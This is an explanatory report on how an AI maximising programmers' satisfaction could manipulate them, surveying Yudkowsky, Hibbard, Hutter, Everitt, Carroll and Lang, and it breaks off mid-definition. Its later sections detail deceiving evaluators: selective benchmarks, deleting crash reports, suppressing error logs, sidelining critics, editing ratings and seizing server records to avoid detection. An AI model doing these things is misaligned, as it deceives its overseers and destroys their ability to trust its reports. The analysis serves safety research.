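# Why an AI told to maximise programmers' satisfaction with code might manipulate the programmers instead

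## The goal and the argument against it

User manipulation is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. It arises when an AI can get closer to its goal by influencing the people it works for than by doing the work they intended. Suppose an AI can edit a program and talk to the programmers responsible for it, and its goal is to make them as satisfied with the code as possible. Whoever chose that goal presumably expected the AI to fix bugs and speed up slow routines. But satisfaction is a state of the programmers, so the AI can also raise it by changing what they believe about the code or what they write on the feedback form.

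The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In 2011 he considered an AI that checks its own code against its programmers' wishes. He warned that rewiring the programmers' brains with nanotechnology might fulfil a preference to “maximize the satisfaction of the programmers with the code” better than any change to the code. Richard Loosemore quotes the passage in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* to attack it. Yudkowsky was writing about the AI's own code, but the same reasoning applies to a payroll system or a web browser. It also applies without nanotechnology, since an AI could do the same kind of thing on a small scale by talking a tired reviewer into overlooking a slow database query.

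### Utility, reward and proxies

An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A utility function gives every outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives chess as an example, with 1 for a board on which the agent has won and −1 for a board on which it has lost. Chess is an easy case because the rules determine who has won. According to the same paper, the main drawback of agents that maximise a utility function is that somebody has to specify the function by hand. No one has a complete definition of good code, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they really want. Here the proxy is a satisfaction score, a number representing how pleased the programmers are, which the AI may take from their reports or infer from what they do.

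Developers train most current systems rather than writing a utility function for them by hand. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded actions more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's opinions, so that the system learns to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Companies use RLHF on chatbots, so a score much like programmer satisfaction already shapes real systems. It is disputed whether a system trained on a reward goes on to pursue that reward, but the argument in its pure form concerns an agent that does maximise the score.

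### The argument in five steps

In this report, manipulation means raising the satisfaction score by changing programmers' beliefs, standards or reports in ways that do not depend on the code being better.

1. Satisfaction with the code is a state of the programmers, and the goal refers to that state.
2. The quality of the code is one cause of the programmers' satisfaction. There are others, such as what they have heard about the code and what they compare it with.
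3. The AI is a maximiser: of all the plans open to it, it takes the one with the highest expected satisfaction score.
4. At least one plan open to it involves manipulation and has a higher expected score than every plan that works through the code alone.
5. Therefore the AI takes a plan that involves manipulation.

In symbols, let C be the set of plans that act only through the code, M the set of plans that rely at least partly on manipulation, and S the satisfaction score. Step 4 is then the inequality

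$$\max_{\pi \in M} \mathbb{E}[S \mid \pi] \; > \; \max_{\pi \in C} \mathbb{E}[S \mid \pi]$$

where the expression on each side is the best expected score that any plan π in the set can reach. Suppose the best rewrite the AI can find would lift the programmers' average rating from 6 to 8 out of 10, and the same rewrite with a misleading speed test attached would lift it to 8.1. A maximiser attaches the speed test. It needs no ill will towards the programmers, and the smallness of the gap does not matter. The only thing in the goal that counts against the misleading test is the drop in ratings that would follow if the programmers found out.

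Step 1 follows from the wording of the goal, and step 5 follows logically from steps 3 and 4. Step 2 is an empirical claim, though hardly anyone would dispute it. The argument therefore depends mainly on steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is true by stipulation in the thought experiment, but someone has to check it for any real machine. Step 4 depends on the AI's abilities and on how alert the programmers are, and it may well be false of a weak system facing careful reviewers. For this reason, the five steps show only that the AI *might* manipulate its programmers, and that nothing in a goal of this kind prevents it.

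### Goals with the user inside them

The same argument applies to many goals that have nothing to do with code. *User maximization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the general principle. Suppose an AI chooses its policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, to maximise some quantity *X*. If *X* includes an interaction with the user, then telling the AI to maximise *X* also tells it to optimise the user. Arbital's example is an AI that maximises the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. The AI can raise this probability by getting better at carrying them out, but if the formula treats the instructions as a variable rather than a constant, it can also steer the user towards easier ones.

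Writing the probability out shows where the extra option comes from:

$$X(p) = \sum_i P(i \mid p)\; P(\text{success} \mid i, p)$$

Here *i* runs over the instructions the user might give. The first factor is the chance that the user gives instruction *i* when the AI follows policy *p*, and the second is the chance that the AI then succeeds. For example, suppose the user can ask for only two tasks, a hard one that the AI completes half the time and an easy one that it completes 99% of the time. If the user asks for the hard task in 80% of cases, *X* is about 0.60. If the AI persuades the user to ask for it in only 20% of cases, *X* rises to about 0.89, even though the AI is no better at either task.

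In the programmers' case, their rating replaces the instruction in the formula. The formula then includes how the programmers respond to whatever the AI does, so a maximiser will influence that response as readily as it will improve the code. The same holds for a goal based on survey answers, thumbs-up clicks, renewed contracts or a customer's word that the job is done. Honest reporting doesn't prevent this, because a programmer who believes a false speed test will sincerely report being pleased with the program.

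Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* states a wider principle that covers user maximisation as a special case. If reaching a goal takes steps that involve the programmers or users, the AI has by default an incentive to influence them, whether or not the goal mentions them. For instance, an AI that could do its task better after improving itself benefits if its programmers don't interfere with the improvement. The programmers are an obstacle here, and the AI would have no further reason to influence them if it could bypass them. An AI that maximises the programmers' satisfaction cannot bypass them, because its score measures their own state.

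Moving the goal from what people report to what people value does not obviously help. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, sums up the difficulty: “Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked.” It considers agents that try to learn what humans value. Such an agent could still have a reason to drug people if the drug made its job easier.

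### The dispute over smiles

Much of this came up in an argument about smiles some years before the code example. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics magazine, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed that designers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness reinforced the intelligent machines' behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard saw part of the danger and warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine might then learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

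In a draft book chapter that circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, since its recogniser might count them as smiles. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called these assumptions contradictory because the scenario needs an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

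Yudkowsky (2006), in a mailing-list answer to Hibbard, argued that intelligence would not prevent this error. “The AI *is* the code,” so it cannot review the code as a set of orders and reject those that seem foolish. Filling the galaxy with smileys looks stupid to the programmers because they compare it with what they wanted, but the AI does not base its choices on that comparison. Further training would not catch the error in time either. A young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody marks them as wrong. By the time it can make them, a few frantic frowns are outweighed by a vast number of smileys.

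All of that concerns a recogniser that has learned the wrong concept. Current image models easily tell a cartoon smiley from a photograph of a face, which favours Hibbard, although a recogniser that does well on ordinary pictures can still fail on pictures designed to fool it. But Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* also describes a case like the programmers' one, with smiles in place of satisfaction, in which the recogniser is perfect and accepts exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it can produce smiles directly, it can fix people's faces in a permanent grin and start making copies. Better recognition would not prevent this, because the recogniser already identifies smiles correctly.

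Hibbard eventually conceded the point about influence, though not the one about molecular smileys. By 2008, Hibbard was proposing that a superintelligent mind must value people's “long-term life satisfaction”, which is even closer to the goal of satisfied programmers. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledged that an AI built this way would maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy, and declared the smiley-face argument moot. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, called this problem “corrupting the reward generator”, where the generator is the people whose happiness the AI is supposed to serve.

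### Hutter and Dewey on agents that people reward

In the 2012 note Hibbard credited two other authors with the general form of the problem. One was Marcus Hutter, who remarked in the 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a clever enough agent might use psychological manipulation, or threats, to get more reward out of its human teachers. The book is about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that no real computer can run exactly. Hutter's later review, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), gives the model in one line, which in simpler notation amounts to this:

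$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(\pi, q)$$

In each cycle, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Each *q* is a computer program that represents a hypothesis about how the world turns actions into observations and rewards, and *Q* is the set of programs consistent with the agent's experience so far. *R*(π, *q*) is the total future reward if the agent follows plan π in a world that works as *q* describes. The plan may depend on what the agent observes along the way. A program's weight falls as its length ℓ grows. AIXI finds the plan with the highest weighted total of *R* across the programs in *Q* and takes that plan's first action. A human teacher appears in this formula only inside *q*, as part of the process that turns actions into reward. AIXI will therefore threaten the teacher if that would get more reward than learning the lesson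 well.

Hutter thought AIXI was more likely to manipulate people than to hack its own reward system. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) gives short answers to a list of questions about AIXI. It answers “Likely yes” to whether AIXI will manipulate or threaten teachers for more reward. It answers “Likely no” to whether AIXI will take drugs, Hutter's term for hacking its own reward system, since an early death would leave it with little reward in the long run. These are informal judgements rather than proven results. Hutter describes most of the questions as open, and in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* adds that many of the answers probably depend on how people bring the agent up.

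Later work has challenged the reason behind "Likely no". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that also foresees trouble if its operators notice it tampering with its reward. It therefore first gains control of its electricity and spare parts, and if necessary much of society, and tampers once that is safe. Hutter's own later work is closer to this view. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review arguments that agents like AIXI would seek power over people in order to intervene in how their reward is provided. They then construct a variant of AIXI that learns not to seek such power, so they do not think every possible learner would seek it.

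The other author was Daniel Dewey, who wrote *Learning What to Value* for the same 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence where Yudkowsky presented work on human values. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard summarises Dewey's paper as arguing that agents with human-designed utility functions will modify their environments to maximise those functions without accomplishing what the designers intended. The people who give an agent its rewards are part of its environment, so the agent can modify them or replace them with something that gives rewards more freely.

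### Loosemore's objections

Loosemore treats Yudkowsky's sentence about the programmers as part of a longer story, in which an AI plans to cover the universe in smiley faces but its design obliges it to check with its programmers first. They say no, so it rewires their brains until they say yes. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult its programmers before acting did not consult them before the rewiring. He argues that the story works only because Yudkowsky has added, without saying so, a rule that efficiency overrides everything else, and that a designer could rank efficiency lower.

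The objection is sound against an AI that must have consent for every action, including any action that affects the programmers' minds. It does not apply to an AI whose goal is to maximise satisfaction, because that AI has no duty to consult anyone. It chooses to rewire the programmers because doing so scores higher, not because it saves effort. The five steps do not rely on an efficiency rule, so ranking efficiency last would not change the AI's choice.

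Loosemore's other complaint, which applies directly to step 3, is that scenarios of this kind assume a machine that reasons by logic from explicit goal statements, computes expected utility and never doubts its conclusions. Loosemore points out that nobody has built a general intelligence of that type, whereas some seven billion human minds work by balancing many weak constraints against one another, so that context can overrule any single goal. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are built more like Loosemore's alternative than like the logic engine. But developers train them to achieve high scores, and experiments are needed to show how far this training makes a network behave like a maximiser.

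## How satisfaction can rise while the code stays the same

An improvement to the code has to pass through several stages before it shows up in the satisfaction score. The code runs, and the programmers see some of what it does. From what they see, they form a belief about how good the code is, and they compare that belief with their standards. If the code seems to meet those standards, they feel satisfied, and they say so when someone asks:

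$$\text{action} \to \text{code} \to \text{what they see} \to \text{belief} \to \text{satisfaction} \to \text{report} \to \text{score}$$

The designers expect the AI to act on the first stage, the code. But an AI that can edit files, write messages or choose which test results to display can also act directly on the later stages. Even an AI that can only edit the program can influence programmers through the comments it writes there.

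### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal influence diagrams to work out which things an agent could gain by influencing. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision, a diamond for the score the agent maximises, and a circle for anything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The programmers' case has a square for the AI's action, a diamond for the satisfaction score, and circles in between for things such as the code, what the programmers see, their beliefs and their standards. Solid arrows run from the action to the code and to every other circle that the AI can affect directly.

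An agent can benefit from influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its score. Suppose the interns never receive the satisfaction survey and never talk to anyone who fills it in. Then no path runs from the interns' beliefs to the score, so the AI has nothing to gain by persuading them.

A diagram can rule out an incentive, but showing that one exists also requires numbers, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another, and in a particular case it may not. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward. A path runs through that function, but the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. Similarly, the AI has no reason to lie to programmers who ignore what it tells them and trust only their own measurements.

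### Six ways around the code

An AI can raise the satisfaction score without saying anything false. Suppose it runs forty speed tests on a new build, which is faster in six and slower in the rest, and includes only the six in its weekly summary. If the programmers think less of the build after looking at tests drawn at random from the full log, that is a sign that the summary was selective.

Outright false persuasion leaves different evidence. If the AI's own mistake crashes the program every night and the AI blames a faulty network switch, its explanation will conflict with the crash records.

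The AI could lower the programmers' standards without making them believe anything false. Whenever a page takes four seconds to load, the AI might mention that many systems of this size take five, and after a year nobody minds the wait. To detect this, someone could remove the label from last year's build and ask the programmers to rate it again. If they know how slow it is and still rate it higher than they did a year ago, their standards have dropped.

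Ratings also depend on the rater's mood. An AI that notices higher ratings on Friday afternoons can send the survey then, just after a message congratulating the team. Because a good mood affects more than opinions of the code, ratings of unrelated things such as the office furniture should rise too. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology would have the same effect more directly, by acting on the brain.

The AI might also change who answers. Suppose eight programmers give the code 7 out of 10 and two give it 2, for an average of 6. If the AI gets the two critics moved to another project, the average rises to 7 although nobody has changed their mind. A rise in the average without a rise in any individual's rating is a sign that this has happened. Hibbard worried early on about an extreme case, a machine that learns to let unhappy people die.

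Finally, the AI can leave the programmers alone and alter their recorded ratings, by preselecting the top rating on the form or writing tens into the database. The recorded ratings will then differ from what the programmers say when a colleague asks them in person. This check, like the others, fails if the AI also controls the evidence it relies on.

### Where teaching ends

Some of these influences resemble what a good colleague does. An AI that has made a sorting routine faster ought to say so, and a programmer who learns why a system checks every payment twice may reasonably be happier with it. A useful test for manipulation is whether the AI's message would have raised satisfaction just as much if the code were worse. A confident tone might have done so, but a speed measurement that the programmers can repeat would not.

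That test is less helpful with standards, because a standard is not true or false in the way a speed measurement is. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) looks instead at how a preference came about. It accepts changes that people bring about in themselves, such as through learning and deliberate work on their own character, and rejects manipulation and induced addiction. It draws on the view that subliminal influence is wrong because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. But programmers may know that the AI keeps comparing their slow pages with slower ones and still get used to slow pages. A score-maximising AI also has a reason to choose its lessons by their effect on ratings. Even if every lesson is honest, it might explain at length why the payment checks take time and never mention how to use a profiler, a tool that shows where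 a program wastes time.

Another approach is to ask the people affected. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, review two tests from the literature on nudging, the practice of steering people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have changed the people judging it, and proposes that they should approve of it both before and after. Pettigrew's test would rule out brainwashing programmers into contentment. It would also rule out pressing a lesson on a programmer who resisted it at the time and was later glad of it, which people generally allow teachers to do.

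### Tampering, and the two problems of wireheading

Everitt and colleagues classify interference with a reward by the part the agent interferes with. The reward function turns information about the world into the number the agent receives. In reward function tampering, the agent improperly influences that function or its output. Feedback tampering is a type of this in which the agent influences the human feedback that trains or updates the function. In input tampering, the agent corrupts the information the function receives. In the most extreme example, an AI builds a "delusion box" around itself and its reward function and so controls everything the function observes.

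"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" uses the example of an agent that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. The user will correct this mistake if the agent visits the user's square. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1, one for each kind of object. An agent that maximises its observed reward uses these squares to set both rewards to +1, then pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

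How the six methods fit this scheme depends on what counts as the reward function. If the programmers' rating is itself the reward, the programmers are the reward function. In that case, showing them selected test results or making false claims is input tampering, because it corrupts what they know but not how they judge. Changing their standards or mood, replacing them with other people and editing their recorded answers are reward function tampering. In RLHF, however, developers commonly use the ratings to train a separate model, which then scores the AI's work. All six methods are then feedback tampering, because they corrupt the ratings that model learns from.

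Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, separates an "easy" from a "hard" problem of wireheading, in which an agent acts on the source of a reward signal instead of doing what the designers meant it to reward. In the easy problem, the designers already have a function they are happy with, but the AI might interfere with the device that computes it. The solution is for the AI to evaluate possible futures with its current function instead of predicting what number the device will show, so that a future with a rigged device scores no higher for being rigged. In the hard problem, the designers want the AI to satisfy a human. They cannot put the human inside the AI as a finished function, and the AI can influence the human.

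Suppose the AI's present function is how satisfied the programmers really are. Writing tens into the database would then achieve nothing, because the programmers would feel the same as before. But lying to them about the crashes would still work, because they would feel better. The easy solution stops the AI from faking the record, but it doesn't rule out any method that changes how the programmers feel. Asking them to judge the AI's plans in advance is one attempt to turn the hard problem into the easy one.

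### If the programmers come to want less

Everitt and colleagues assume that the user intends a single fixed task. This leaves out the hardest case to assess, in which the programmers' wishes change.

People can feel satisfied, and their wishes can be satisfied, meaning that they got what they wanted. Programmers who want fast code and wrongly believe they have it are satisfied only in the first sense. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, discusses someone who strongly wants not to be deceived. If what matters is whether people's wishes about their own lives come true, deceiving this person is bad for them even if they never find out. Lowering the programmers' standards doesn't create the same mismatch. If they used to want pages to load within one second and now only want them to load within four, a four-second page satisfies them in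 both senses.

The programmers are then better satisfied on one way of counting, which Parfit calls a summative theory. It gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, in proportion to its strength, and adds them up. Parfit objects with an imaginary case in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you have ample supplies for life. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. Suppose the fulfilled desire counts for 10 each day, and your continuing wish not to be an addict counts for −2. The drug then adds 8 to your total every day, so a summative theory implies that the person who addicted you made you better off.

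Parfit finds this implausible. Ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have does not solve the problem. People in great pain would prefer not to have their desire for the pain to stop, so ignoring that desire would imply that the pain is not bad for them. Parfit instead counts only "global" preferences, which concern a part of one's life considered as a whole, or one's whole life. On this view, the drug does not benefit you, because you would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to stop.

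An AI could do something similar to programmers without a drug. It might get them into the habit of wanting a green tick beside their names each morning, and then supply the ticks. Parfit's answer still works if the programmers wish they had never started to care about ticks. It works less well for lowered standards, because it relies on the addict having the same global preference before and after becoming addicted. Programmers who have got used to pages that take four seconds to load may look back on their old standard as fussy. Where preferences conflict, Parfit suggests comparing their strength. If I would be mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, staying at home gives me the better evening. But an AI that can change programmers' preferences may also be able to change how strong those preferences are.

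Heathwood defends the summative view in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*. He finds it hard to imagine someone who strongly wants a thing, knows that they are getting it and feels no pleasure. If the injections are pleasant, they are much like a daily coffee. Heathwood also considers an eccentric billionaire's offer of a new city, career and circle of friends, none of which appeals to you. A pill will gradually make you want them and stop missing your old life, and you will end up with more of your desires fulfilled than if you had stayed. Heathwood would refuse the offer but accepts that the new life would be better for the person who took it. By the same reasoning, programmers with lower standards might be better off.

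*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), by contrast, holds that satisfying a preference a system has induced is not the same as flourishing, which it associates with commitments that people have thought about, endorse and can still revise. On this view, it matters whether the programmers could return to their old standard if they saw a faster system.

Whichever view is right, the AI has not done what its designers wanted. Parfit and Heathwood ask what is good for the person whose desires change, but the code also affects people whose desires have not changed, such as an employee who waits four seconds for a payslip to load.

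### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues put the problem of changing preferences into mathematical form. The standard model of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function, which scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The total score over *H* steps is

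$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\hat\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the AI's action, and $\hat\theta_t$ is the cognitive state whose reward function judges step *t*. The designers have to decide which state that is. They might choose the person's state at that moment ($\theta_t$), at the end ($\theta_H$) or at the start ($\theta_0$).

Carroll and colleagues treat any departure from how the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing as influence, including side effects that don't benefit the AI. For example, an AI that writes mediocre code for years may lower the programmers' standards just by getting them used to it. A causal influence diagram shows only which things an agent could benefit from influencing, so it can miss effects like this.

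An AI that judges each outcome by a person's preferences at that moment can gain by changing those preferences. In one example, an AI can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob at first values being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer, who values more of it at 100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30, while exposing him every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI converts him. Similarly, an AI could irritate programmers for a month by telling them that four seconds is normal, then get good ratings from them for years.

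Judging by Bob's final preferences is worse because, once converted, he also approves of the step that converted him. This gives the AI a reason to convert him even if it has only one step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, where people compare a model's answers after reading them, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have swayed them.

An AI that serves people's initial preferences can still manipulate them. It leaves the original Bob alone, but if he had started out as a believer, it would have kept him one and pulled him back if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues describe the same effect in the cooking game Overcooked, with a player who at first cares only about delivering plates of soup but comes to enjoy whatever they do. A robot that serves the player's initial taste has a reason to stop them from putting an onion in the pot, in case they start to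 like it. Serving initial preferences can also change a person for the worse. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he values each further step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare five other objectives:

| Objective | How it judges the AI | Where it fails |
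|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing | The AI cannot help people improve on their natural course, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | By the preferences of the moment, with a ban on altering how preferences develop | In most of the examples, the only optimal policy is to do nothing |
| Myopic | By the preferences of the moment, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, because its costs come later |
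| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | The designers have to pick the set, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | By whether every cognitive state the person could reach would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last of these extends Pettigrew's before-and-after test to everything the AI does. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would.

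Another example suggests that a cleverer formula would not help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. After exercising, she is glad she did, and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired. The states, actions and numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would allow the trainer and forbid the conspiracy theories, but no rule based only on the mathematics can do both. Teaching programmers to care about testing and teaching them to put up with crashes could also have the same mathematical structure, so the designers would have to say which they want.

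## When manipulation scores higher than better code

An AI that maximises satisfaction will mislead its programmers only if it expects this to score higher than honest work on the code. It might expect this for either of two reasons. Manipulation may take less time than improving the code, since an hour spent trimming the error log might please the programmers as much as a week of repairs. Manipulation may also score higher than even perfect code could.

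Manipulation can take less time than improving the code, which matters most to an AI that is short of time. If an hour of manipulation has the same effect on the programmers' satisfaction as a week of repairs, the AI can spend the rest of the week adding features, and the programmers will be happier than if it had only done the repairs. This motive weakens as the AI gets better at programming, because an AI that could repair everything in seconds would save almost no time by manipulating the programmers.

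The other motive can remain even when the AI can write flawless code. Suppose the programmers would rate such code 8.8 out of 10 on average, because one dislikes the programming language and two others always want another feature. Improving the code can't earn the remaining 1.2 points, but changing the programmers could. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example is about this kind of limit. If the programmers instead give full marks to any program that passes its tests, an AI that can write such a program gains nothing by manipulating them.

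### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A payroll program crashes several times a night. If the AI spends a week on honest repairs, it fixes most of the crashes and the programmers' satisfaction is 7.4 out of 10. It could instead delete the crash reports. Satisfaction is then 9 if the programmers don't notice and 1 if they do. If *p* is the probability that they notice, the expected score for hiding the crashes is

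$$9(1-p) + 1 \cdot p = 9 - 8p$$

Hiding and repairing score the same when 9 − 8*p* = 7.4, which gives *p* = 0.2. At *p* = 0.15, hiding has an expected score of 7.8, so a maximiser deletes the reports. At *p* = 0.3 the expected score is 6.6, so it does the repairs.

More generally, let *H* be the score for honest work, *U* the score for hiding that goes unnoticed, and *N* the score if the programmers notice. As long as *H* lies between *N* and *U*, hiding pays whenever *p* is below

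$$p^{*} = \frac{U - H}{U - N}$$

Changing one number at a time shows how sensitive the choice is:

| Change to the example | Hiding pays if the chance of notice is below |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The AI gets better at repairs, which now score 8.6 | 5% |
| The AI adds a persuasive progress report, and unnoticed hiding scores 9.8 | 27% |
| The AI has a plausible excuse ready, and hiding that the programmers notice scores 4 | 32% |
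| The designers add a penalty, and hiding that the programmers notice scores −11 | 8% |

Skill at persuasion can therefore raise the score the AI gets when it hides something successfully, make programmers less likely to discover what it hid, and soften their reaction if they do.

Better checking has the opposite effect. If the programmers start comparing the crash reports with the server's own record of restarts, and this raises *p* from 15% to 30%, the AI does the repairs even though its goal hasn't changed. The AI acts on its own estimate of *p*, so it will try to hide crashes that the programmers are likely to find if that estimate is too low, and will do the repairs even when nobody is checking if it is too high.

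Penalties are less useful than they seem. Even if programmers gave the lowest possible rating, 0, when they noticed a hidden crash, the break-even point would only fall from 20% to about 18%. To penalise hiding more heavily, the designers have to add a separate penalty to the AI's goal. If the programmers notice only 2% of hidden crashes, that penalty has to bring the score for a noticed crash below −71 before honesty scores higher on average.

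Whether manipulation scores higher also depends on the time horizon. Suppose the AI maximises its average weekly rating, and repairs would earn 7.4 every week. If it hides the crashes instead, the programmers have a 5% chance each week of finding out, after which they always rate the program 1. Hiding gives the higher expected average only over periods of seven weeks or less. Over a year, its expected average is about 3.7.

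But a long horizon also gives the AI time to prepare. It could do honest repairs for ten weeks while gradually taking over maintenance of the server's records, then hide the crashes for the other forty-two, when nobody can discover them. That plan gets an average score of about 8.7.

For this reason, a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence about how a stronger system with the same goal will behave. Suppose the current version would have a 30% chance of being caught if it deleted the reports, so it does the repairs. The next version is better at hiding deletions and has a 15% chance of being caught, so it deletes the reports. After seeing a year of honest repairs, the programmers have no warning of the change.

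A stronger system can also search through more plans. Suppose one plan in a thousand would fool the programmers and score higher than any honest plan. An AI that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. If it considers a thousand, the chance is about 63%, and if it considers ten thousand, it is almost certain to find one.

A stronger AI is better at repairing code as well as at hiding crashes, so it will not necessarily behave worse. If its repairs score 8.6, hiding crashes scores higher on average only when the chance of discovery is below 5%. The outcome depends on whether the AI's repairs improve faster than its ability to hide crashes. But repairs cannot do better than flawless code, and if flawless code scores 8.8, hiding crashes still scores higher on average when the chance of discovery is below 2.5%.

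Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of what the designers really want. Programmer satisfaction is hackable by this definition. At *p* = 0.15, switching from repairs to deletion raises the expected score from 7.4 to 7.8 but leaves the payroll program crashing. Skalse and colleagues also show that measuring fewer things, or ignoring small differences between outcomes that are about equally good, usually doesn't make a proxy unhackable.

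### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In the payroll example, the programmers either find out about the deletion or suspect nothing. In practice, people are often unsure what happened, and they rate the AI's work based on what they think is most probable. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF rewards in that situation.

In the main example, an AI installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. The human evaluator sees only the log. Installing the driver is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA as well is worth 10 more, and a failed attempt costs 5. The AI can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The evaluator dislikes this trick, and a failure hidden this way costs a further *r* points.

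Suppose the log shows that the driver is in place but does not mention CUDA. Either the AI never tried to install CUDA, in which case its work is worth 1, or it tried, failed and hid the failure, in which case its work is worth −4 − *r*. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of $p_H$, the work appears to be worth

$$(1 - p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H(-4 - r) = 1 - p_H(5 + r)$$

A failure that the AI reports openly is worth −4. Hiding it therefore looks better to the evaluator whenever

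$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With *r* = 5, honesty scores higher than hiding a failure only if the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is more likely than not. If the evaluator minds a hidden failure no more than an open one, so that *r* = 0, hiding scores higher unless they are certain that the AI has hidden something.

Suppose that *r* = 5 and that the CUDA installation works 60% of the time. Installing it openly is worth 5 points on average, while installing it with the error messages switched off is worth 3. If the evaluator's suspicion is 20%, the second method appears to be worth 6.2, and RLHF trains the AI to use it. If the suspicion is 70%, it appears to be worth 4.2, and RLHF trains the AI to install CUDA openly. Nobody discovers hidden failures in this example, so the AI learns to install CUDA openly only if the evaluator is suspicious enough.

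Lang and colleagues then generalise. Let *s* be everything that happens while the AI works, *G*(*s*) how good it really is, and *O*(*s*) the part that the evaluator sees. From *O*(*s*), the evaluator forms a belief *B* about what happened. The apparent value of *s* is the average of *G* over the possibilities *s′* that the evaluator has in mind:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

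The designers want a policy π with a high average value of *G*, written *J*(π). RLHF instead favours a high average value of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. The evaluator may overestimate or underestimate what happened, and the size of the error is

$$E^{+}(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

With a bar for the average under a policy, Lang and colleagues define two ways for a policy π to go wrong compared with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It shows *deceptive inflation* if the evaluator overestimates it more and it looks better:

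$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) > \bar{E}^{+}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

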